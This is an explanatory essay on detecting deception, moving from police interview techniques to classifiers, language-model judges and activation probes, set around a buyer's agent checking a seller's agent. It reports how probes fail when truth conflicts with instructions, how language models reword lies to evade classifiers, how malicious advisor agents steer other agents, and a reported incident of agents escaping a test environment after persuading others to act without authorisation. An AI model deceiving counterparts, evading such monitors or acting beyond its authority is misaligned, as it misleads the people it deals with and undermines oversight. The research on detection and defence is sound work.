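In the strategic use of evidence, a technique that Pär-Anders Granhag, Leif Strömwall and Maria Hartwig developed in Sweden, police question suspects before telling them what evidence there is against them. Some police manuals instead recommend revealing the evidence at the start, in the hope of frightening suspects into confessing. Suppose police find a man's fingerprints in a murdered woman's flat. If they tell him, he can say he knew her and had visited. If they don't, and he thinks he left no trace, he may say he has never been there, which the fingerprints contradict.

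The technique relies on a difference in strategy between guilty and innocent people. Guilty suspects avoid incriminating facts and deny them if asked. Innocent ones tend to assume that the truth will come out, so they volunteer awkward facts. As Masip and Herrero describe it, the interview has five steps:

1. Find evidence in the case file that the suspect probably doesn't know about.
2. Ask for a free account of what happened, without revealing the evidence.
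3. Ask specific questions, some of which the evidence already answers.
4. Repeat the account back, so that the suspect can correct it and then commits to it.
5. Reveal any contradictions and ask the suspect to explain them.

Hartwig and colleagues tested whether it matters when an interviewer reveals evidence, using 58 participants, 33 of whom had committed a mock crime. The same evidence, two witnesses and some fingerprints, pointed to all the participants, and all of them denied involvement. A separate group of 116 observers judged the recorded interviews. They were right 43% of the time when the interviewer had revealed the evidence at the start and 62% when the interviewer had held it back. Most of the gain was on lies, where accuracy rose from 41% to 68%.

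Training the interviewers produced a larger effect. In a 2006 experiment, 82 police recruits each interviewed one suspect, after half of the recruits had been trained in the technique. The trained recruits judged 85% of suspects correctly (d′ ≈ 2.1), compared with 56% for the untrained recruits (d′ ≈ 0.3).

Each recruit made only one judgement, so the 85% comes from 41 judgements. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 93%, compared with about 41% to 70% for the untrained recruits. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The experiment also guaranteed that the interviewer had evidence to hold back, and that innocent suspects had a harmless reason for having left it. Without such evidence, an interviewer has nothing to compare the suspect's account with.

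A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and colleagues found that suspects contradict the evidence more when the interviewer doesn't reveal it at the start. Researchers disagree about whether to reveal all the evidence at the end or gradually.

The buyer's agent can recognise a false answer if it looks up the machine's service history before asking when the last service was. Asking "We see that the last service was two years ago, is that right?" would reveal what it found and give the seller's agent a chance to fit its story to the record.

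### Asking questions with useful answers

Questioning a speaker helps a listener detect deception only when honest and dishonest people answer in recognisably different ways. According to Levine's review *Active Deception Detection* (2014), people who merely interact with or question a speaker detect deception about as well as those who only watch.

Levine, Blair and Clare (2014), in *Diagnostic Utility*, ran six experiments on how the choice of questions affects lie detection. In one, judges saw interviews built on three different sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on the questions and the judges' experience. An accuracy of 32% is worse than guessing, which means that the answers carried information but judges drew the opposite conclusion from it. Badly chosen questions can make honest people nervous and unsure, and listeners then take them for liars. In two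 of the experiments, the questions misled federal investigators but not students, so experience lowered accuracy.

Later studies found the same pattern with smaller gains. Levine (2023), in *Deception detection and question effects*, showed English-language interviews with Americans to 81 South Korean students, whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65%. The maximum may have been lower because people listening in a second language rely more on demeanour and less on content. Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, tested military officers from various countries and found that accuracy rose with questions about content and context. The officers they classed as experts did worse than the others.

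The highest accuracy rates come from experts who asked their own questions. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes a professional interrogator who correctly classified all 33 students he interviewed after they had played Levine's trivia game. He spent about four minutes with each student, asking how they knew the answers they had got right, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. He also told them that cheating for money would be less serious than cheating to sabotage the study.

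However, only four of the 33 students had cheated, and all four confessed during the interview, which left no lies to detect. Someone who called every student innocent without meeting them would have been right 88% of the time.

A follow-up with five US federal agents is better evidence. The agents judged 87 of 89 interviews correctly (97.8%), according to Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014). Cheating had occurred in 40 of the games, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of them. Of the 55 interviews without a confession, 49 were with honest people and six were with cheaters. The agents made only two errors in all, so they must have caught at least four of the six cheaters who did not confess. This is a good result, but six cases are too few to estimate how well experts detect lies that people stick to.

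Both studies mainly show that skilled interviewers can get people to confess. Students who watched the agents' recordings were right 93.6% of the time, which makes sense if most of the guilty had confessed on tape. For the first interrogator's recordings, Medical Xpress reports 79.1% accuracy and Jarrett reports 92.7%.

Interviewers can also use questions to make lying harder. Vrij and colleagues had guilty and innocent suspects tell their stories in reverse order, on the theory that the extra mental effort would overload liars. British police officers who watched the recordings judged 58% of the reverse-order stories correctly, compared with 46% of those told in normal order. This approach still relies on the speaker's behaviour, and it produced a smaller gain than withholding evidence did in the recruits' experiment. A later study by the same group only partly supported the theory.

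### Agreement with the facts

People often test a story by looking for contradictions within it. Blair and colleagues use *coherence* to mean agreement among the statements of one or more speakers, and *correspondence* to mean agreement with what the listener knows from elsewhere. In 2018 Blair, Reimer and Levine argued for "the superiority of correspondence over coherence", and Sánchez and Masip cite their article as evidence that contextual information improves accuracy.

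Testing for coherence can fail because liars can prepare for it. In 2009 Vrij and colleagues interviewed 20 pairs of people who had eaten lunch together at a restaurant and 20 pairs who had committed a mock theft but claimed to have been at lunch. Each pair had ten minutes to prepare before its members were interviewed separately. On questions they could anticipate, the guilty pairs agreed with each other as well as the innocent ones did, so an interviewer could not have identified the liars from agreement on those questions alone.

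The guilty pairs gave inconsistent answers to questions they hadn't expected, such as where things were in the restaurant, and drew inconsistent sketches of its layout. A statistical rule based on how well the two sketches matched correctly identified 80% of innocent and 75% of guilty pairs. Such rules often do worse on new cases, and this one was based on 40 pairs. The method also requires two witnesses who can't confer. Two AI agents running on copies of one model may give matching answers even without conferring, so their agreement can be weak evidence.

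Honest people can also give inconsistent accounts. A seller might honestly say a car was serviced in March in one message and April in another because the work ran over the end of the month. A contradiction justifies asking again, but it is weak evidence of a lie. A mechanic's record showing no service in either month is much stronger evidence against the seller's claim.

### Checking the seller's three claims

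If the buyer's agent gives the seller's message a single honesty score, one claim that it has confirmed can make the other two look better than they deserve. It does better to take the three claims separately:

| Claim | Plausibility test | Independent source | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic serviced the machine in March | Does a service then fit the machine's age and hours of use? | The mechanic's own records | What did the mechanic do, and what did they recommend that nobody has done yet? |
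| Another buyer has offered 900 | Do similar machines sell for about 900? | The marketplace's record of bids, if it keeps one | Is the offer in writing, is it still open, and can the marketplace confirm it? |
| The seller is a certified dealer | Do dealers in this kind of machine normally hold a certificate? | The certifying body's register | What is the certificate number, and which machines does it cover? |

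The questions are meant to catch misleading truths as well as lies. If the buyer's agent asked "Did the service take place?", the seller's agent could answer truthfully and still mislead. A false answer to the more specific question also gives the buyer's agent a definite claim to check against the record.

The sources have to be independent of the seller. If the seller's agent sends a scan of the mechanic's invoice, the scan is part of the seller's account, and the buyer's agent still has to confirm it with the mechanic. It should also look up the mechanic's contact details itself, since a phone number from the seller could lead to anyone. Where it can, it should check with the source before questioning the seller's agent, and not reveal the result until the seller's agent has answered.

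A rough calculation shows why this is worth more than studying the message. Suppose one in ten such service claims is false. Suppose also that the mechanic has a record of 95% of real services, and that a record turns up by mistake for 5% of false claims. If the mechanic finds no record, the chance that the claim is false is:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

If the mechanic does find a record, the chance falls to about 0.6%. An unusual lack of detail in the message raised the chance of a lie from the same 10% to only about 13%. The mechanic can't tell from the record whether a false claim is a lie or a mistake, but either way the workshop would be paying for a service that didn't happen.

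The figures for the mechanic are invented, and a mechanic who is a friend of the seller would be a much worse source. The buyer's agent may have no outside source at all for the rival bid. The price may be plausible and the seller's agent may answer every question smoothly, but both could be true even if there were no other buyer. Until someone other than the seller confirms the bid, the buyer's agent can ignore the 900 when working out what the machine is worth to the workshop.

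## Whether machines can read lies in text or in model internals

When the buyer's agent has no outside source to check the rival bid, it can judge only the seller's message. People detect lies little better than chance, but a program might do better because it can weigh hundreds of features of a text at once. When the writer is a language model, researchers can also record its internal calculations as it writes, which nobody can do with a human mind.

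### Adding up weak signals

If *n* independent cues each separate lies from truths by *d* standard deviations, together they give a separation of *d* × √*n*. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 55.2% for single verbal cues that a program counts, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.26. Twenty-five such cues, if independent, would give 0.26 × √25 = 1.3, and a judge who combined them optimally would be right about 74% of the time. Real cues overlap, so a program would need more of them for the same gain.

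Researchers train text classifiers on many statements labeled "truthful" or "deceptive", and the classifiers learn which patterns of words go with each label. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers across 25 years of research and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on an even mix of lies and truths, 20 percentage points above the human average.

Some of those labels are doubtful. Only 12% of the 289 reports in the review used statements that someone could fully check, such as descriptions of a video. In about a quarter, researchers inferred who was lying, for example from a court's decision or readers' impressions. A classifier trained on readers' impressions learns to imitate readers, who are poor judges of lies.

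Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers on a separate dataset. After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues estimate that classifiers were about five percentage points less accurate on a separate dataset than on other statements from the training dataset. Large language models were about one point less accurate than simple statistical models. Older methods in which people code the statements by hand reach about 70% accuracy, so Loconte and colleagues suspect that judging lies from words alone can be at most 70–75% accurate.

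An accuracy of 74% is also less useful when lies are rare. Suppose that one in ten service claims is false, and that a classifier is right about 74.4% of false claims and 74.4% of true ones. If it flags a claim, the chance that the claim is false is:

(0.1 × 0.744) ÷ (0.1 × 0.744 + 0.9 × 0.256) ≈ 24%

That is a real increase from 10%, but a missing record at the mechanic's raised the same figure to 68%.

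### When only the writer's belief differs

Classifiers may score highly because of how researchers collected the statements. If the honest hotel reviews come from a travel website and the fake ones from paid volunteers, a program can learn to tell guests from volunteers without learning anything about lying. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such differences. They counted a text as deceptive if its writer argued for a claim they didn't believe, whether or not the claim was true.

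Each participant saw five pairs of statements. Each pair had one accurate and one inaccurate statement, such as "Camels store fat in their hump" and "Camels store water in their hump". Participants picked the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed that they believed it, and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants their texts would appear in a public forum.

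This gave 968 German and 804 English texts. In an earlier German collection of 1,031 texts, the researchers asked people what they believed only after they had written, when some might have come to believe the position they were defending.

None of the usual verbal cues correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections. Some did in four older English datasets, but not consistently. A measure of authentic-sounding language correlated with honesty in opinion essays and with deception in descriptions of plans for the week.

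The researchers compared classifiers that used counted features, language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled texts, and language models only prompted with instructions. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a class's texts that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. Random guessing scores about 0.5. On one older dataset of opinions, the feature-based classifiers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and the fine-tuned model close to 0.8. Both fell to around chance on the new texts. Prompted models did no better than 0.53 to 0.57 on the new texts, apart from one score of 0.73 that came largely from labelling every text deceptive.

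With a simple prompt, the models labelled most of the new texts truthful. The researchers had told them to judge the author's intent, not the facts, but when the models explained their wrong answers, they often cited factual correctness or personal opinions as signs of honesty. Larger models leaned towards "truthful" with every prompt, while smaller ones leaned towards "deceptive" when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning.

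This test is hard and perhaps unfair, because most sentences in a "deceptive" argument for an assigned position may be true, as in a school debate. A seller's agent does something similar when it argues for a high price whatever the machine's condition. Classifiers lost five points on separate datasets, which suggests that they learn something that carries over, although two datasets of fake reviews may share the same flaws.

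### Rewording a lie

Even if people's lies leave traces in their wording, a liar can have a language model reword the lie. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classifier trained on short personal stories. Some writers described an event from their own lives, while others read a summary of someone else's event and made up a story about it. The classifier was right about 78% of the stories it hadn't seen before.

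The researchers took stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. They asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite the true stories to look false and the false ones to look true, while keeping the meaning and roughly the length. The rewriters had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each. Other people checked whether the new versions still matched a summary of the event. The researchers dropped the 70 human rewrites that matched worst, along with 52 of the model's attempts that were too short.

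| Who rewrote the stories | False stories that passed as true | True stories that passed as false | Classifier's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 46% |

The two accuracies are almost equal, but Llama's success depended much more on the direction of the change. People succeeded about half the time both at making a false story look true and at making a true story look false. Llama nearly always succeeded at the first and almost never at the second.

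To make a story look true, people reworded it to add the kind of detail that goes with real memories and to cut words about thinking. They did the reverse to make it look false. Llama added detail and cut words about thinking for both goals.

Pfründer and colleagues suggest that making a lie look true only requires removing the signs of deception, because the classifier defaults to "truthful" without them. But a truth only looks false if someone adds the right signs, and they think the model has no good representation of those. This may be because honesty training teaches it to equate deception with factual error.

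It is also possible that Llama's ordinary prose happens to resemble what the classifier had learned to treat as true. To check, the researchers had Llama paraphrase the stories once without mentioning deception. This made 35% of the false stories pass as true, compared with 54% on the first attempt when Llama was trying to disguise them. The disguise therefore worked, but plain rewording did much of the job. (Some of the 35% may be chance, since the researchers had picked stories on which the classifier was unusually confident.)

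A seller's agent puts everything the seller tells it into its own words, and that alone may remove some signs of a lie. This rewording matters more to a buyer than deliberate disguise, because the agent doesn't normally see the buyer's classifier and so can't test several versions of a message and keep the one least likely to be flagged.

A seller who knows how the buyer judges messages can deceive the buyer more easily. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite false stories from the same collection to fool a simple word-counting classifier, and told it which words mattered most. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. When GPT-4o aimed its rewrites at human readers instead, the classifier still scored 63%. Readers who judged by the amount of detail did no better than chance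 on the rewrites aimed at them, but better than chance on those aimed at the classifier. Keeping the method secret therefore offers some protection, though less against rewording not aimed at any judge.

### Language models as lie judges

A buyer's agent can also judge directly whether a message is a lie, but early models usually judged statements to be true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected almost 1,000 judgements from people and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People called 59–64% of the statements true and were right 50–53% of the time. The models called 67–99% true, even when prompted to be suspicious, and GPT-4 didn't raise the possibility of deception unless asked. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports 4,800 judgements from eight models. Models that reason before answering called statements true less often than the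 other models did, but still more often than people do.

A language model can believe most people in one setting and disbelieve most in another. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It called 71.7% of people's statements about their friends true, but when it judged interviews with students who might have cheated in Levine's trivia game, it called more than three-quarters of them liars.

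In one of these studies, according to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the model was right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. It therefore called 80.5% of the truths lies, which gives:

d′ = z(0.858) − z(0.805) ≈ 0.21

c = −½[z(0.858) + z(0.805)] ≈ −0.97

The model's sensitivity is almost the same as the human average of 0.20. It caught far more lies than people do only because it labeled nearly everyone a liar, which makes it very inaccurate when most people are honest. On a set of interviews with a realistic share of liars, the model was right 15.9% of the time, while people judge the same interviews correctly more than 70% of the time.

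*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested how well four models could detect lies when given the principles of seven theories of deception, one at a time. In half the runs, the models could also look up passages from each theory's main publications. They judged 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Over 39,200 judgements they were right 54.6% of the time, and looking up passages made no difference.

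The choice of theory changed the answers a great deal without making them much more accurate. Average accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%. With the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as suspicious, the models called 32.2% of statements true. With truth-default theory, they called 88.1% true. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had no useful evidence, and did not give them more evidence. (Levine, whose own theory was among the seven, took no part in building the systems or analysing the results.)

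Telling a buyer's agent that sellers leave out checkable details may therefore make it reject more messages without making it better at picking out the false ones.

The four models included the older GPT-4o and Llama 3, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. A stronger model has more knowledge and may detect more contradictions. But any amount of added ability seems unlikely to help a model judge whether a stranger's stated opinion of a friend is sincere, because the text may contain no evidence either way.

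### Reading a model's activations

For a language model, there is more to examine than the text. As it processes each token (a word or part of one), it computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers are called activations, and they may differ between a lie and an honest statement even when the words are identical. A linear probe is a simple program that looks for such a difference. Researchers build one as follows:

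1. They collect answers from a model that they know to be honest or false.
2. They run each answer through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last. This gives a list of numbers, *h*, for each answer.
3. They find a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for lies and low for honest answers. The weights together are called *w*.
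4. For a new answer, they compute the same sum and flag the answer if the result is above a threshold.

The usual formula turns the sum into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant offset. The probe is linear because it only weights the activations and adds them up.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher lie score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

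The strongest case for probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, whose dataset contains 163,016 transcripts with and without knowing falsehoods. The researchers trained a hidden goal into one of two models. Both models then gave the same denial of having that goal, so only one was lying, and no reader could have told which from the text. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, which is a d′ of about 3.4. The probe was a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once. Earlier researchers had found simpler probes ineffective in the same setting.

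The researchers trained the probe to detect statements that the model believes to be false, not true statements that mislead. The probe might therefore miss much of the deception in the grocery-haggling experiment, where the agents misled by omission and framing far more often than they lied.

### Role-play and the stress tests

A seller's agent plays a role, so it is unclear whose beliefs a probe should track. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the model's *default belief*, which is what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To check this belief, they asked each question five times and dropped questions that the assistant got wrong. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat, because its default belief is that the Earth is round. This is an odd use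 of "lying", but it suits a listener who wants the facts.

Researchers had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They compared the characters' answers with the same models' answers as ordinary assistants. Most of the earlier probes they tested separated the two sets of answers well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

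But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character, and every true one came after an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character instruction. They then built tests in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted what a character believed, or broke an instruction. In one example, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but uses the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which has the right format but the wrong sum.

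The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 for five of the earlier probes and the one that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
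| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The proposed mix of facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier probes fell below chance when the instruction no longer revealed the answer. All five failed when telling the truth meant breaking a rule. One probe scored 0.032, which means it almost always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Its scores seem to depend a good deal on whether the model obeyed, and obedience usually goes with truth because developers train models to be honest.

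*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains this failure. If the true answer is also the prescribed answer in every training example, a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" are the same probe. When the instructions call for a lie, the better this probe detects the prescribed answer, the worse it detects the truth, and its AUROCs for the two add to exactly 1. Testing it on more examples of the original kind won't reveal the problem. Two probes that were perfect on such examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials where truth and instruction conflicted.

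Von Klinski and colleagues therefore changed the training examples. Their probe is still linear and learns from simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, but some examples now contain an instruction to give the wrong answer. These examples include both right and wrong answers, labeled by whether they are true, so following the instruction no longer predicts whether an answer is true. Across the three models, the probe's AUROC on the role-play answers was at least 0.900.

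Its perfect scores on the extra tests are less impressive, because the researchers designed its training around the problems those tests measure. On one of the other models, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all the extra tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction, so there are probably other misleading patterns that nobody has identified. The tests also concern facts that a model knows from training. The seller's agent knows only from its instructions or files that there is no rival buyer, and *Telling FIBS* tests that kind of falsehood more directly.

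Detectors can also do worse on lies that a model tells without being instructed to. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated lies from truthful answers almost perfectly when researchers had told the model to lie, scoring 0.90 to 1.00. It scored only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model lied without such an instruction. Few sellers will write "lie about rival bids" in their agent's instructions. They are more likely to ask for the best price, and any lies that follow would be the kind this detector identified poorly.

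A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many lies at the threshold someone would actually use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

### What a counterpart lets the buyer see

The company that runs a model can read its activations, but another agent dealing with that model normally sees only its messages. A seller could run a probe on its own agent and report the score, but the buyer would have to decide whether to trust that report, as with any other claim the seller makes.

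The buyer's agent could instead run the seller's messages through its own model and probe that model's activations. *AgentDecept* did something similar by replaying one model's recorded actions through another and reading the second model's activations. This can pick up signs of deception in the recorded text. But two identical denials, one honest and one not, would produce identical activations in the buyer's model, so the probe would lose the ability to tell them apart, which made the result in *Telling FIBS* so striking. Using a copy of the seller's model wouldn't solve this, because the activations also depend on instructions and files that the buyer doesn't have.

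Judges that read only text can still be useful when the text contains enough evidence. In an account of a competition on catching lies by language models, the research group EleutherAI reports that such judges did much better than it had expected, and that a small trusted model worked well on most forms of deception by much larger ones. A careful reader with access to the seller's file, which lists no other buyer, can see that the claim of a rival bid is false, but the buyer's agent sees only the claim.

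A marketplace that hosted both agents could run a probe on the seller's agent and pass the result to the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent would then depend on the marketplace's honesty and the probe's error rate, much as it depends on the mechanic's honesty and records when it checks the service.

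## Whether AI agents can tell good advice from bad

If the buyer's agent can't see the seller's files or the activations of the seller's agent, it can judge only the message. It could fail because its model can't work out that a claim is doubtful, or because the model can but doesn't unless something prompts it. A designer needs to know which, because a prompt or a fixed procedure may be enough to fix the second problem, while the first requires better evidence or a better model.

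### Discounting a speaker with something to gain

The seller's agent benefits if the buyer believes the rival bid is real. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models take such motives into account.

In the first experiment, two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. The first player had easy pictures and the second had hard ones with the same answers. The second player could then revise their estimate after seeing either advice that the first player had chosen to send or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards secretly observed answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved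 further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. Asking the models to reason step by step made them move further in every condition, and usually much further than people do.

The second experiment used a formula for how much a recommendation should count. It assumes that speakers choose what to say by weighing the listener's gain, *R*<sub>L</sub>, against their own, *R*<sub>S</sub>:

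*R* = *b* × *R*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *R*<sub>S</sub>

Here *b* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The higher *R* is, the more likely the speaker is to make the recommendation. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to estimate how good the option is.

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less to the buyer than its price. A speaker either recommends it, with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*R*/4)), or says nothing. A friend with *b* = 0.8 and nothing to gain would recommend a good machine 88% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time, so the friend's recommendation raises the chance that the machine is good from 50% to 88%. A seller with *b* = 0.2 who earns 10 from the sale would recommend a good machine 92% of the time and a bad one 82% of the time, so the seller's recommendation raises the chance only to 53%.

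Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from people who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned by recommending. The researchers used each model's ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentive to predict its rating of the recommended option. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. Models that reason before answering had lower correlations, from 0.33 to 0.72. A high correlation shows that a model discounted recommendations in line with its own ratings of the speakers and their incentives, whether or not those ratings were accurate.

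The third experiment replaced these short scenarios with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19, but rose to between 0.03 and 0.31 when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The increase was statistically significant in eight of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

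Every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than in the invented scenarios. That would lower the correlation even if the models reasoned just as well, so the fall may look worse than it is. But the added sentence recovered some, though not all, of the loss without giving the models new facts about any channel, which suggests that they had been neglecting motives they could have considered. The models were also more consistent on short transcripts than on long ones, so other material in a message may distract them from the speaker's motive.

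These models are now old, and the experiment measured their opinions of products, not what they would have bought.

### Acting on an advisor's suggestions

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, had newer models act on advice in three environments:

- Web navigation (four tasks): follow links between real web pages to a safe download of a video game, avoiding pages with viruses.
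- Online shopping (ten tasks): choose the best of four listings for the same kind of item without falling for a scam. The listings and scams were real.
- Code merging (ten tasks): choose which of four proposed changes to a program repairs a security flaw. The other three only appear to repair it or add new flaws.

The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The advisor was GPT-5, which knew the right answer and wrote a sentence or two of argument before each decision. It had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice. For example, when the agent was choosing a 1969 Camaro, the helpful advisor recommended a car with documented recent repairs, while the malicious one recommended a convertible at half the price of the more expensive cars.

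The table gives the share of tasks that the agents solved, averaged over the six models.

| Environment | No advisor | Malicious advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online shopping | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average by about 41 percentage points, and good advice raised it by about 20. With a malicious advisor, the agents did slightly worse at shopping than if they had picked one of the four listings at random.

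The researchers then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step towards it). Actions suggested by malicious advisors averaged −0.47 and those suggested by good advisors +0.54. All six models rated good advisors' suggestions higher on average. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but don't, because they naively trust the advisor. They relate this to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment, apparently after some had persuaded others to take unauthorised actions.

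### Is naive trust the explanation?

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The agents solved 71% of the tasks alone, so they could often find the right answer when nobody argued against it. They failed the other 29% without an advisor, so lack of ability explains some of the failures. Malicious advice raised the failure rate to 69%, so more than half of the failures in that condition were due to the advice.

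The ratings are weaker evidence of what the agents do when nobody asks for a rating. Asking "How good is this action?" tells the model to evaluate it, much as asking "lie or truth?" takes people out of Levine's truth-default. The ratings show that models can evaluate an action when asked, but not whether an agent that followed bad advice skipped the evaluation or made one and then let the advisor's argument change it.

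One of the researchers' tests suggests that the second possibility, persuasion rather than naive trust, plays a part. They warned the agents that the recommendation could be "helpful or manipulative" and told them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. If the agents had simply been assuming good faith, this warning should have restored most of the lost success. Instead, it raised success under malicious advice from 30.6% to 48.7%, recovering less than half of the loss. In code merging, it made almost no difference (0.8 points).

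The code advice helps explain why. In one example, the malicious advisor objected that the correct change would miss certain unusual web addresses, which sounds like the kind of specific technical point a careful reviewer would raise. An agent could distrust the advisor and still find this objection convincing.

Researchers could separate trust from persuasion by giving some agents only a recommendation, such as "choose listing C", and giving others the same recommendation with an argument for it. If both groups followed it equally often, that would suggest they trusted the advisor. If the group given the argument followed it much more often, that would suggest the argument persuaded them, and much of the problem would remain even if agents were warned about the advisor's motives.

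The experiment is also small. It included only four web navigation tasks, so Claude Opus 4.8's 75-point fall there amounts to three tasks. Robinson and colleagues report that a model's success without advice did not predict its success under malicious advice (a correlation of 0.28), but they had only 18 pairs of model and environment, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The overall fall in success under malicious advice is much better supported, because it appeared in every model and every environment.

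### A procedure for weighing advice

Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that keeps the advisor's argument away from the part that decides. It keeps two numbers between 0 and 1. One, τ, is a fixed estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. The other, λ, is an estimate of how useful the advisor is, and it changes with each piece of advice. At each decision, the harness does the following:

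1. It asks the model to turn the advice into a single action, such as "choose listing C".
2. In a separate conversation that does not include the advice, it asks the model to estimate the value *v* of that action, from −1 to 1.
3. In a third conversation, it asks the model what it would do with no advisor.
4. It uses *v* to update λ.
5. It gives the model's own choice a score of τ and the advised action a score of λ, and takes the action with the higher score. If the two are the same action, there is nothing to decide.

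The update treats (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 as the likelihood of this advice from a good advisor, *L*, and 1 − *L* as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability *p* that the advisor is good, and λ moves part of the way towards *p*:

*p* = *L*λ ÷ [*L*λ + (1 − *L*)(1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + α × |*v*| × (*p* − λ)

The constant α sets the size of the steps, and the researchers used 0.5. Suppose that λ starts at 0.5 and the model gives the advised action a value of −0.6. Then *L* is 0.2, *p* is also 0.2, and:

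new λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41

If the agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, τ is 0.7. The agent ignores the advice because its own choice scores higher than the advised one.

The harness is slow to accept good advice. If the model gives every advised action a value of +0.6, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.59, then 0.67, then 0.73. With τ at 0.7, the agent follows the advisor against its own judgement only after the third estimate.

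In shopping and code merging, each task was a single decision. If λ resets to 0.5 for every task, one favourable estimate raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4, which can't exceed 0.75. With τ at 0.7, the agent would follow advice it disagreed with only if *v* was above about 0.89. This explains much of the harness's loss under good advice.

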